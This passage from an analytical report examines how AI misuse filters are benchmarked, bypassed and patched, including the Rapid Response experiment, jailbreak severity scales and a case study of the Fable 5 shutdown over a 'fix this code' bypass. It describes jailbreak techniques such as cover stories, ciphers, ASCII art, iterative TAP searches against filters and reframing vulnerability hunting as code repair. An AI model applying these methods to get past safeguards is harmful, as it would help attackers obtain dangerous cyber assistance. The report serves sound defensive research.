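| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, but it almost disappears for LlamaGuard-3-8B because that filter caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Young recommends Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for its small gap, but that filter missed about half of the harmful prompts everywhere and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

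Young suggests that some filters may have seen the public prompts in training, but says the study can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in style. Public prompts tend to ask openly for something harmful, while Young wrote many of the new ones to sound like academic research or company business. One example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which an honest security officer might well ask. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points.

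Qwen3Guard scored much better in a later test. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters and general language models from 17 developers. Qwen3Guard-8B, on its strict setting, caught 94.9% of 1,100 harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. The researchers had written or generated about 680 of the harmful requests themselves. Even if all the misses were among those 680, the filter caught at least 91% of them.

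New wording alone therefore doesn't explain the drop Young found. Waibl and colleagues used only requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, while the purpose of most of Young's new prompts was hidden. Qwen3Guard seems to handle new requests well when their purpose is clear, but badly when a cover story makes them look legitimate.

### What filters learn from examples

Two other experiments isolate the effect of unfamiliar prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a classifier that scored 100% on a random tenth of the prompts, set aside for testing. The prompts came from shared templates, so the test closely resembled the training data. When the researchers kept three types of attack out of training and tested mostly on those, accuracy fell to 75.5%.

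In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a similar test on 18 collections of prompts, using classifiers that read a language model's internal state instead of the text. Fomin trained each classifier on all but one of the collections, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every collection. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.996 with the usual random split and 0.912 with whole collections left out. The share of such pairs ranked wrongly therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

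Part of the problem is that a filter can score well by recognising which collection a prompt came from, because several collections contain only attacks or only harmless text. Fomin trained another classifier to name the collection, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

Waibl and colleagues found a related problem in their own test. A small model from the French company Mistral scored a suspicious 97% in an early run, and they realised that another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After they had the prompts paraphrased, its score fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores barely changed.

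A filter can also learn to recognise the form of a jailbreak without learning what makes a request harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that two specialised filters, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, recognised some known jailbreaks but caught none of the plain questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Specialised content filters did far better on plain requests in the 2026 test, but detectors built for jailbreaks still reacted to the form of the prompt. Half of the jailbreak detectors that Waibl and colleagues tested flagged more than 50% of harmless requests written as jailbreaks. The median for general language models used as filters was 14%. Lakera Guard, the detector that caught the most jailbreaks, stopped 95.3% of them and 81.9% of the harmless requests written in the same forms.

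Filters also miss some attacks that are already known. Waibl and colleagues tested 19 systems on an old one, in which the request is written as a picture made of typed characters (ASCII art). Seventeen of the systems caught fewer than half of these prompts. The other two did better, but they also flagged most harmless prompts in the same form.

Results also go out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) followed a classifier trained on one month of jailbreaks and harmless conversations and found that it eventually became ineffective as attackers' methods changed.

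### One attempt or many

A fixed test set is useful for comparing filters on the same prompts and checking that a patch hasn't reopened an old gap. It also gives a minimum estimate of the risk, because an attacker can reuse any prompt that got through. But the test counts each prompt once, while a real attacker can keep trying after a block.

If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success, as in Anthropic's test, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.956ⁿ. This passes one half at the sixteenth attempt. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers may never succeed if they repeat a failed idea, or may need fewer tries if they learn from each block. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its filters online, the filters held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all the test questions.

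Xin and colleagues measured the effect of feedback directly in a small additional experiment. They attacked Mistral-7B, behind OpenAI's moderation filter, with TAP, which keeps rewriting a prompt until a judge classifies the target's answer as harmful. In the standard version, the search stopped at the first answer classified as harmful, even if the filter would have blocked it, and 28.4% of the attacks got through. When the search continued until the answer also passed the filter, the success rate rose to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The average number of rewriting rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4.

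## How is a new bypass patched, and how quickly?

An operator can add a blocking rule within minutes of learning about a bypass. A complete patch usually takes longer, because people also have to confirm the report, judge how dangerous the bypass is and check that the new rule doesn't block too many ordinary users. The table gives rough estimates for a company with a safety team and tools prepared in advance.

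| Step | Likely time | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the bypass | Minutes to months | The people who use it keep it secret |
| Reproduce it | Minutes to a day | It works only some of the time |
| Grade it | Hours to days | Experts have to judge how much the answers would help an attacker |
| Generate variants | Minutes to hours | Some variants come out harmless or garbled |
| Change the filter | Minutes for a text rule, hours or days for a classifier | Engineers have to prepare training data |
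| Test on harmless requests | Minutes on stored requests, days on live traffic | People have to review what the new rule blocks |
| Release the change | Minutes to days | The company tries it on a few users first |

### Confirming a report

Companies learn about bypasses from their own monitoring, from posts online and from people who report them. Anthropic has a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Monitoring can use slower methods than a filter because no user is waiting for the result. A large reasoning model or a person can read stored conversations hours later and find ones that the filter should have blocked.

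An engineer then tries to reproduce the bypass. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that worked once may fail the next time. If an attack works one time in ten, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten attempts will all fail, and the engineer may then wrongly dismiss the report. For the same reason, a few failed attempts after the patch are weak evidence that it works. If the attack still worked one time in ten, it would take 29 attempts to bring the chance that they all fail below 5%.

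The engineer also has to find out which layer failed. Retraining the input filter might fix the problem if the filter scored the prompt just below its threshold, but it wouldn't help if a programming error kept the text from reaching the filter.

A bypass of one company's model often works on others too. In April 2025 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, described two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models with almost the same wording. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, therefore proposes that US agencies collect reports centrally, reproduce each attack along with variants of it, and test it on models from across the industry. That would warn other companies sooner, but it would also gather working attacks in one place.

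### Grading a jailbreak

A company with many open reports has to decide which to fix first. For ordinary software flaws, companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. In 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

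An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes skill and effort | The model does most of the work |
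| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. An attacker might need no special knowledge of language models to use a jailbreak, but still need to be a good hacker to use the answers. The capability gain is lower if many of the answers are wrong and only an expert can pick out the right ones.

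The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level but not lower it. They could raise it, for example, if the jailbreak had uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software or if the company had no prospect of patching it soon.

Anthropic's worked example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find Log4Shell in a program. Every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0 however easy it is to use. In December 2021 the same jailbreak would have received a higher level, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then.

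A grade can therefore go out of date. It falls as ordinary tools gain the same capabilities, and it rises if someone publishes a technique that only a trusted reporter had known. The assessor needs to know what other models and tools can currently do, and reasonable experts may disagree about that. This makes grading one of the slower steps, and a company would be unwise to wait for a final grade before adding a temporary rule.

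CNAS proposes four slightly different axes. One is "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. Anthropic has no separate axis for this, although it matters a great deal to someone who wants a model to carry out an entire attack. CNAS also ties the grade to the response, which could range from a patch to identity checks or cutting off public access. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed its own CVSS-style system, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, so the industry seems to be settling on similar criteria.

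### Fast patches and broad patches

The quickest patches tend to be either narrow or costly to ordinary users. The table ranks them by speed, again with estimated times.

| Patch | Time to make | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off access to the model | Minutes | Every attack, along with all harmless use |
| Block a text pattern | Minutes | The reported wording and close copies |
| Lower the blocking threshold | Minutes | Attacks that scored just below the old threshold, and more harmless requests |
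| Add the attack to a similarity database | Minutes | Many paraphrases of the attack |
| Add a sentence to a written policy | Minutes to hours | Versions that the filter's language model connects with the new sentence |
| Retrain a classifier on the attack and its variants | Hours to days | The same kind of attack and many altered versions |
| Redesign the filter | Weeks to months | Possibly a whole family of disguises |

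An operator can block the reported wording at once while engineers retrain the classifier. Anthropic also used a retrained classifier to address the bypass reported in Fable 5 in June 2026. Once the retrained classifier catches the attack, the operator can remove the temporary rule. If operators never remove these rules, they pile up. Fifty rules that each block one harmless request in 10,000 could together block as many as one in 200.

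### The Rapid Response experiment

Whether fast patching is worthwhile depends on how much a filter can learn from a single reported attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), working partly at Anthropic, tested this most directly in *Rapid Response*. They noted that attackers had broken even strong defences within hours of release, and proposed that developers put more effort into watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each whole class of them after seeing a few examples.

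Their benchmark uses six published jailbreak strategies, such as hiding a request inside another task, approaching it gradually over several turns, or writing it in a cipher. The researchers applied each strategy to three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. A defence could learn from the first set. The second set tested it on the same strategies with new requests, and the third tested it on altered strategies, such as a different cipher. The protected models were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind the input filter Llama Guard 2.

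In the hardest version of the test, the defence received one successful attack per strategy. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, summarised how that attack worked and wrote up to 1,000 new attacks per strategy in the same style for other harmful requests. The researchers call this "proliferation". They gave the generated attacks, along with harmless prompts, to five defences.

| Defence | What it did with the examples | Results |
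|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the filter | Retrained Llama Guard 2 on attacks and harmless prompts | Best on both original and altered attacks |
| Text patterns | A language model wrote regular expressions that matched the attacks | Strong on the original attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embeddings | Trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the prompts | Weakened considerably on altered attacks |
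| Examples in the filter's prompt | Showed Llama Guard 2 the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt | Lost less on altered attacks than text patterns or embeddings did |
| Defensive text | Added a reminder of the model's principles after the user's prompt | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on the originals |

After one example of each strategy, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the original strategies and 93.6% on the altered ones. If an attack had worked 500 times in 1,000 attempts, it would then work about 2 times if it used an original strategy and 32 times if it used an altered one.

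Text patterns also reduced the success rate of the original strategies more than 15-fold after one example. This is surprisingly good for such a simple rule, probably largely because a language model wrote patterns for thousands of variants and checked them against harmless prompts. When the researchers used more examples, up to 25 per strategy, success rates for both original and altered attacks generally kept falling, but for fine-tuning and text patterns, most of the reduction on the original attacks came from the first example.

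The generated variants helped the fine-tuned filter most. When the researchers fine-tuned it on copies of the single example, 12% of attacks in the combined test sets still succeeded. With variants from 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, about 1.3% did. The variants roughly halved the attack success rate against text patterns and embeddings, but hardly improved the defensive text. Attacks on the fine-tuned filter succeeded about 40% less often when the strongest model wrote the variants than when the weakest did, though the improvement was uneven.

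Many of the generated variants were also faulty. One was supposed to use the original strategy to request a dangerous device, but it asked for a device to warn a community in an emergency. A filter trained on this as an attack may learn to block harmless requests. Peng and colleagues didn't remove such failures by hand, and their best defence still worked well, but an operator has good reason to check the variants before training on them.

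The results are strong evidence that a patch can cover much more than the prompt in the original report, but weaker evidence about how it would fare against real attackers. The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so nobody studied the patched filter to find what it still missed. All the altered attacks also used strategies that the defence had already seen. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works might design attacks to evade it.

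Developers have since made the same idea routine. *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* describes GPT-Red, an OpenAI system that searches for weaknesses in other models so that OpenAI can train new models against the attacks it finds and similar ones. Jasmine Cui, an independent researcher, objects in the article that this gives models a list of things not to do, and that no list is complete. The fine-tuned filter in the 2024 experiment blocked most altered attacks, so her objection applies mainly to strategies that neither the developer nor its automatic attacker has found.

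### Checking the patch on harmless requests

The operator also has to test the patch on harmless requests, because a rule that blocks everything would pass any test on attacks. Peng and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of messages that people sent to ChatGPT. All five defences blocked more of these messages than before, by margins the researchers considered acceptable, and fine-tuning caused only a very small increase. After retraining the filter, the researchers reset its threshold so that it refused the same share of requests in the training data as before. The drop in successful attacks therefore came mostly from the filter telling attacks and harmless prompts apart better, and hardly at all from blocking more of everything.

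This test was easier for the filter than real use would be. The harmless prompts used to train the filter also came from WildChat, and the researchers suspect that this similarity explains part of the good result. Two programs had also removed inappropriate messages from the collection, so it probably contained few of the borderline questions that filters most often block by mistake.

A company can do better with its own traffic, but it needs a lot of it. If a new rule blocks none of *n* randomly chosen harmless requests, an engineer can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 3/*n*. The engineer would therefore need about 30,000 harmless requests with no blocks to show that the rule blocks fewer than one in 10,000. The CISPA researchers measured LlamaGuard at 0.03 seconds per request, and at that speed one copy of the filter could check all 30,000 in 15 minutes. A reasoning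 model that took seven seconds per request would need more than two days, unless the company ran many copies at once.

Random samples also contain few people from small groups, so a patch against hacking requests might block half of all security analysts and barely change the average block rate. A good starting point for a separate test would be Anthropic's list of uses that Fable 5's filters are supposed to allow, which includes analysing logs, fixing known flaws and taking malware apart to see how it works.

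Testing a new rule on stored requests doesn't show how people will react to it, and someone has to read the requests it newly blocks to decide whether they were harmless. Operators learn more by running the rule in log-only mode for a few days, but the bypass stays open in the meantime. If the bypass is severe, operators usually do better to switch the rule on immediately, accept some mistakes, and narrow the rule as complaints come in.

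### Patching every 24 hours

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the cycle on a fixed schedule and describes how an imaginary developer might do it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a set level. The researchers, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote theirs for a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

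The developer in their example collects jailbreaks that its output classifiers detect, people post online, or outsiders submit for a reward. It also buys them on black markets if a novice could afford them. Every 24 hours, it adds the new jailbreaks to the training data and updates both the filters and the main model. Retraining the main model daily would be demanding in practice because each new version would need its own tests. Updating only the filters would be much easier. The retraining in the 2024 experiment used about 10,000 to 12,000 prompts and a filter with 8 billion parameters. That probably takes no more than a few hours on one modern AI chip.

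The developer tests the whole defence by paying a "red team" of testers to attack it and measuring how long they need to get answers to a set of harmful requests. This test can understate the value of daily patching. Suppose the set contains 60 requests and a tester finds a universal jailbreak in the morning. The tester has all 60 answers by evening, before the patch takes effect, so patching doesn't change the score. A real novice might spend most of that day in a laboratory and have use for only three answers before the patch blocked the other 57.

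Clymer and colleagues correct for this by patching during the test after 24 hours or once a tester has obtained as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day, whichever comes first. In their example, that number is three. If each patch fully worked, the tester would need a new jailbreak after every three answers, or 20 jailbreaks in all for the 60 requests.

This correction depends on the attacker asking questions gradually. Someone who knows that a patch will come within a day has good reason to ask as many questions as possible at once and save the answers. That is harder if each question depends on the result of the previous experiment, as it may in biology, but easy if the attacker can write all the questions beforehand. Experts would therefore have to justify the limit of three separately for each kind of attack.

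A test can also contain too few jailbreaks to measure patching. If testers find only one in several months, the result depends heavily on whether that one was easy to patch. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several edited versions of each jailbreak and giving them to different testers, who then try to keep them working. The developer should also train on the testers' attacks only through the normal patching process. Otherwise, the filters would become unusually good at stopping those testers, and the test would underestimate the danger from other attackers.

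The daily patch might fail, so the imaginary developer also allows itself one month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access when its estimate of the risk approaches the limit. When the researchers simulated a sudden universal jailbreak that no patch could stop, the risk took about three months to pass the limit. They stress that the month is arbitrary and the simulation's numbers are only examples. They also assume that a serious attempt takes at least two weeks. If a universal jailbreak let someone cause great harm within a few days, a month would be much too slow, and they leave that case unsolved.

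### Recorded patch times

In the fastest well-documented fix, OpenAI patched two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, within one business day of receiving the report. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre, found the flaws in July 2025. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could use them to take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time.

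Other fixes to OpenAI's agents took days or weeks. On 4 August 2025, the security company Aurascape reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode that could have let users bypass safeguards. OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Zenity reported a flaw on 4 June 2026 that let an attacker run a hidden agent with access to a victim's connected services. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the flaw on 8 June.

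These three cases are weak evidence of how fast a company can patch a filter. They all involved faults in the software around the model, where a programmer can often find the fault, correct it and confirm that the attack no longer works. Filter bypasses seldom have such a definite fix. Companies and security firms also like to publicise quick fixes, so slow ones are probably under-represented.

OpenAI's work with the UK's AI Security Institute gives a better idea of how quickly filters can be patched. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its testers could study unreleased prototypes, internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. The teams met about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked them again.

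The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports during these months. Some led OpenAI to train its classifiers further, including on universal jailbreaks that the institute had found by hand and with automatic searches. Others led it to change the product's code or how it enforced its policies. In several cases, harmful text could enter or leave the system without going through moderation, which classifier training could not have fixed. The institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but this took about three months of repeated patching with exceptional access, far longer than the one-day fix for ChatGPT Agent.

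Some bypasses seem to keep working after a company has marked them as fixed. *Anthropic* (2026), published on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr on 5 December and citing the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, relays a complaint from a security researcher. In July the researcher, who had worked with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked both reports as "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market listing, the researcher retried one of them, called "Inception", and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher also complains that Anthropic didn't answer emails about it.

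If this account is right, not even the narrowest patch in the table of fast and broad patches was in place, since a rule matching the reported text would have stopped the identical prompts. CERT/CC's April 2025 notice had already listed a jailbreak named "Inception" as affecting Claude. If both names refer to the same technique, it had been public for about 19 months.

The prompts may have still worked for reasons less damning than neglect. Anthropic may have fixed one model and then released another without the fix, or it may have given the report a low grade because the answers added little to what anyone could find online. The prompts may also have bypassed only the model's trained refusal, in a subject that Anthropic's strictest filters don't cover. None of these reasons would justify telling a reporter that the problem was resolved while the same prompts worked. A company can catch such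 cases with little effort by saving every reported attack and rerunning them all before each release.

### Before anyone notices the bypass

All these patch times start when someone reports the bypass. Attackers may have been using it for much longer:

time exposed = time until someone notices + time to patch

If a bypass goes unnoticed for 60 days and the patch takes one day, attackers have 61 days to use it. Patching in an hour would shorten that period by less than a day, while noticing the bypass twice as fast would shorten it by 30 days. Peng and colleagues didn't have to address how a bypass gets noticed, because they assumed that the developer could find harmful answers by checking them after users had received them. They also note that a company is more likely to learn of a bypass in time if well-meaning people find most bypasses, using methods similar to those of malicious users.

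Later checks don't always catch what a filter missed. If an output filter failed because the answer was in an unfamiliar code, a second classifier with the same training will probably fail too, even if it has more time. A more capable model or a human reviewer has a better chance, but no company can have people read everything.

However, a provider may detect attackers before they succeed. By the end of the UK institute's tests, developing a universal attack took so many failed attempts that OpenAI expected to detect the attacker through monitoring and eventually ban the account. OpenAI had switched off banning so the testers could continue. Real attackers could be banned, but they could spread their attempts over several accounts or buy a finished attack from someone else.

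People who make money from a bypass also have a reason to keep it secret. Mascellino reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (July 2026) that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial tool that uses jailbroken Claude models to attack computer systems. A seller like this loses the product if a customer reports how it works. But sellers have to deal with strangers, so the developer can be a customer too, which is why Clymer and colleagues include buying jailbreaks in their patching plan.

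Rapid patching works best when each use of a bypass does little damage and a serious attack takes many steps, because the developer then has time to notice and respond. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid patching alone where a single answer could directly cause great harm. In that case, the developer might not discover the bypass until after the harm has happened.

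## What did the Fable 5 case show about patching and its price?

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, three days after the model's release. Anthropic took the model offline, publicly patched its filter with a new classifier while the government waited for the result, and brought the model back on 1 July. Few filter patches are documented in such detail, and the record also includes a good deal about the harmless requests that the filters blocked.

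### The launch filters

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters built to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as "distillation", which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a filter flagged a request, the user got a notice and an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

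The filters did well in tests before the launch. Outside testers who were offered a reward spent over 1,000 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak. One testing partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing.

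Anthropic expected some attacks to get through, and tried to arrange the filters so that most of these would gain the attacker little. It did this with a safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and those above 0.7 are dangerous. An attacker rewords a dangerous request and lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.6. A filter that blocks from 0.7 would miss the reworded request, but one with a safety margin that blocks from 0.4 would still catch it. The same rewording might get a routine security question past the stricter filter by lowering its score from 0.5 to 0.3, but that question was probably harmless.

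Anthropic calls this last case a minor jailbreak. The margin does not help if the attacker rewords the dangerous request so that it scores below 0.4. It also makes the filter block every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7, even when nobody is attacking.

### A jailbreak that Anthropic disputed

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny prompted the model with the help of several AI agents and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

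Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. The classifiers run separately, so they would still have blocked anything really dangerous. It also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the filters.

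Anthropic has a point, because an answer about psychological manipulation doesn't show that a filter for cyberattacks has failed. But Anthropic was judging its own product with records that only it could search, while everyone else had some screenshots and the company's statements. A fixed list of forbidden questions would settle such disputes better. Anthropic used one in its 2025 public contest, where it counted a universal jailbreak only if a participant got answers to all the questions.

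Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model. Anthropic doesn't count this as a security failure because it publishes these instructions itself.

### "Fix this code"

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass that led to the shutdown. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and creator of Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. She describes the test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source programs with publicly known flaws and on new programs in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to "review the code for security issues", but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, in several manual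 steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

The two requests require much of the same work, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Fix this code* that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses. The Amazon researchers only had to describe the task by its harmless purpose, and didn't need a cipher or odd spelling.

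A request to fix a file is hard to classify under Anthropic's rules. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to fix simple flaws and flaws that someone has already identified. It also allows many requests to find flaws that other models could find, but blocks a large share of them as part of the safety margin. It tries to block all searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss. The request could belong to any of these groups, depending on how well hidden the flaws are, and nobody knows that until the model has looked, so an input filter has to guess. An output filter can check the finished repair, but it would have to determine whether a weaker model could have found the same flaw.

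### How serious was it?

Amazon first took its findings to Anthropic, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned them to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

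On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign national, including those living in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and some of its own staff were foreign nationals. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

US officials considered the bypass a threat to national security. One told Axios that they did not regard other companies' models as threats of this kind, because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. Their best argument is that the public was using a model with Mythos's abilities, and the filters did much to keep those abilities out of reach. Researchers had bypassed the filters within days by rewording a request, so officials could reasonably worry about what else would get through.

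They also objected to Anthropic's response. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

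Anthropic and the government disagree about how much warning the company had. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the order gave no details of the concern. A person close to the company told Axios that officials had called at 1 p.m. and allowed 90 minutes to take the models down. But an official told Axios that the government had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relays a similar account from Politico.

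Anthropic had better evidence about the danger itself. It ran the same tasks on other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and cheap. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale that assigns the lowest grade to jailbreaks that give an attacker nothing beyond existing tools.

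Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. People who defend software need a model that can repair a file, explain the repair and write a test for it, which she considers the most valuable thing a model can do for them. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Anthropic had asked for Moussouris's opinion, but she told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison (2026) quotes, that the company was not paying her.

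Anthropic's comparison shows convincingly that the Amazon researchers got little they couldn't have got elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about what else their method could do. Less capable models can often find flaws that are already public, and probably many that researchers have planted for a test. A test using these flaws can't show whether "fix this code" would also get Fable 5 to repair, and so reveal, a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. Answering that would require code with real, unpublished flaws that Opus 4.8 misses.

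A worldwide shutdown therefore seems out of proportion to the demonstrated harm, although officials had some reason to doubt the filters. The politics around the order also make it a poor guide to the severity of the jailbreak. The government and Anthropic were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Senator Mark Warner asked, in remarks that CyberScoop published, whether objective security concerns were behind the order. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch only days earlier.

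### What the 18 days measure

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The controls take effect and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 14 June | Senior Anthropic engineers are in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks have ended without agreement |
| 18 June | Politico reports that the two sides are working on a deal |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
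| 30 June | The government lifts the controls and Anthropic announces its new classifier |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The controls lasted 18 days, and users waited one more day. Engineering and negotiation overlapped during that time, and Anthropic's account doesn't include the dates when its engineers started and finished training the new classifier. They could have had it ready in a few days and spent the rest of the time testing it and convincing officials. The 18 days are therefore only an upper limit on the time it took to build this patch and get the government to accept it, provided that work started after the order. Counting from Amazon's first report to Anthropic would probably add one to three days.

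People also disagreed beforehand about how long the work should take. Sacks wrote that the problem "should be easily resolved", while security experts told the Financial Times that a fix would need weeks of research and might not prevent new jailbreaks. The outcome fits either view because outsiders don't know how the time was divided.

The government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Anthropic supplies that version with the cybersecurity filters lifted, so a better filter for Fable 5 can hardly explain the decision. Officials must have been satisfied about something else, such as who would have access, which suggests that the talks mattered a great deal.

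The shutdown also changed who was harmed by a slow patch. Normally the model stays in use, and attackers can exploit the bypass until engineers fix it. Here, attackers had less than four days, from the launch to the evening of 12 June. After that, each extra day of work left ordinary users without the model and gave attackers nothing. These conditions are so unusual that the 18 days are hard to compare with other companies' patch times.

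### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a small share of the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company trained the classifier specifically on the behaviour in the report, so this is a good result for closing a known gap, but it is weaker evidence about other wordings of the same task. In the Rapid Response experiment, retrained filters did worse on altered attacks than on the originals.

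According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the filters before and after the patch and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This praise also covers the filters that the Amazon researchers had bypassed, so it is better evidence about the whole system than about the patch.

Sending blocked requests to a weaker model can limit what the patch achieves. When the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, an attacker who wants only those flaws may be delayed only slightly. The patch helps only when Fable 5 would have found a flaw that Opus 4.8 can't.

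The harm to honest users also depends on how difficult their requests are. A programmer with a simple bug will often get an equally good fix from Opus 4.8, while a security team with a difficult bug loses the help it most needs. Fallbacks are therefore much less disruptive than refusals, but both their benefit and their harm come from the hardest requests.

### The price for ordinary users

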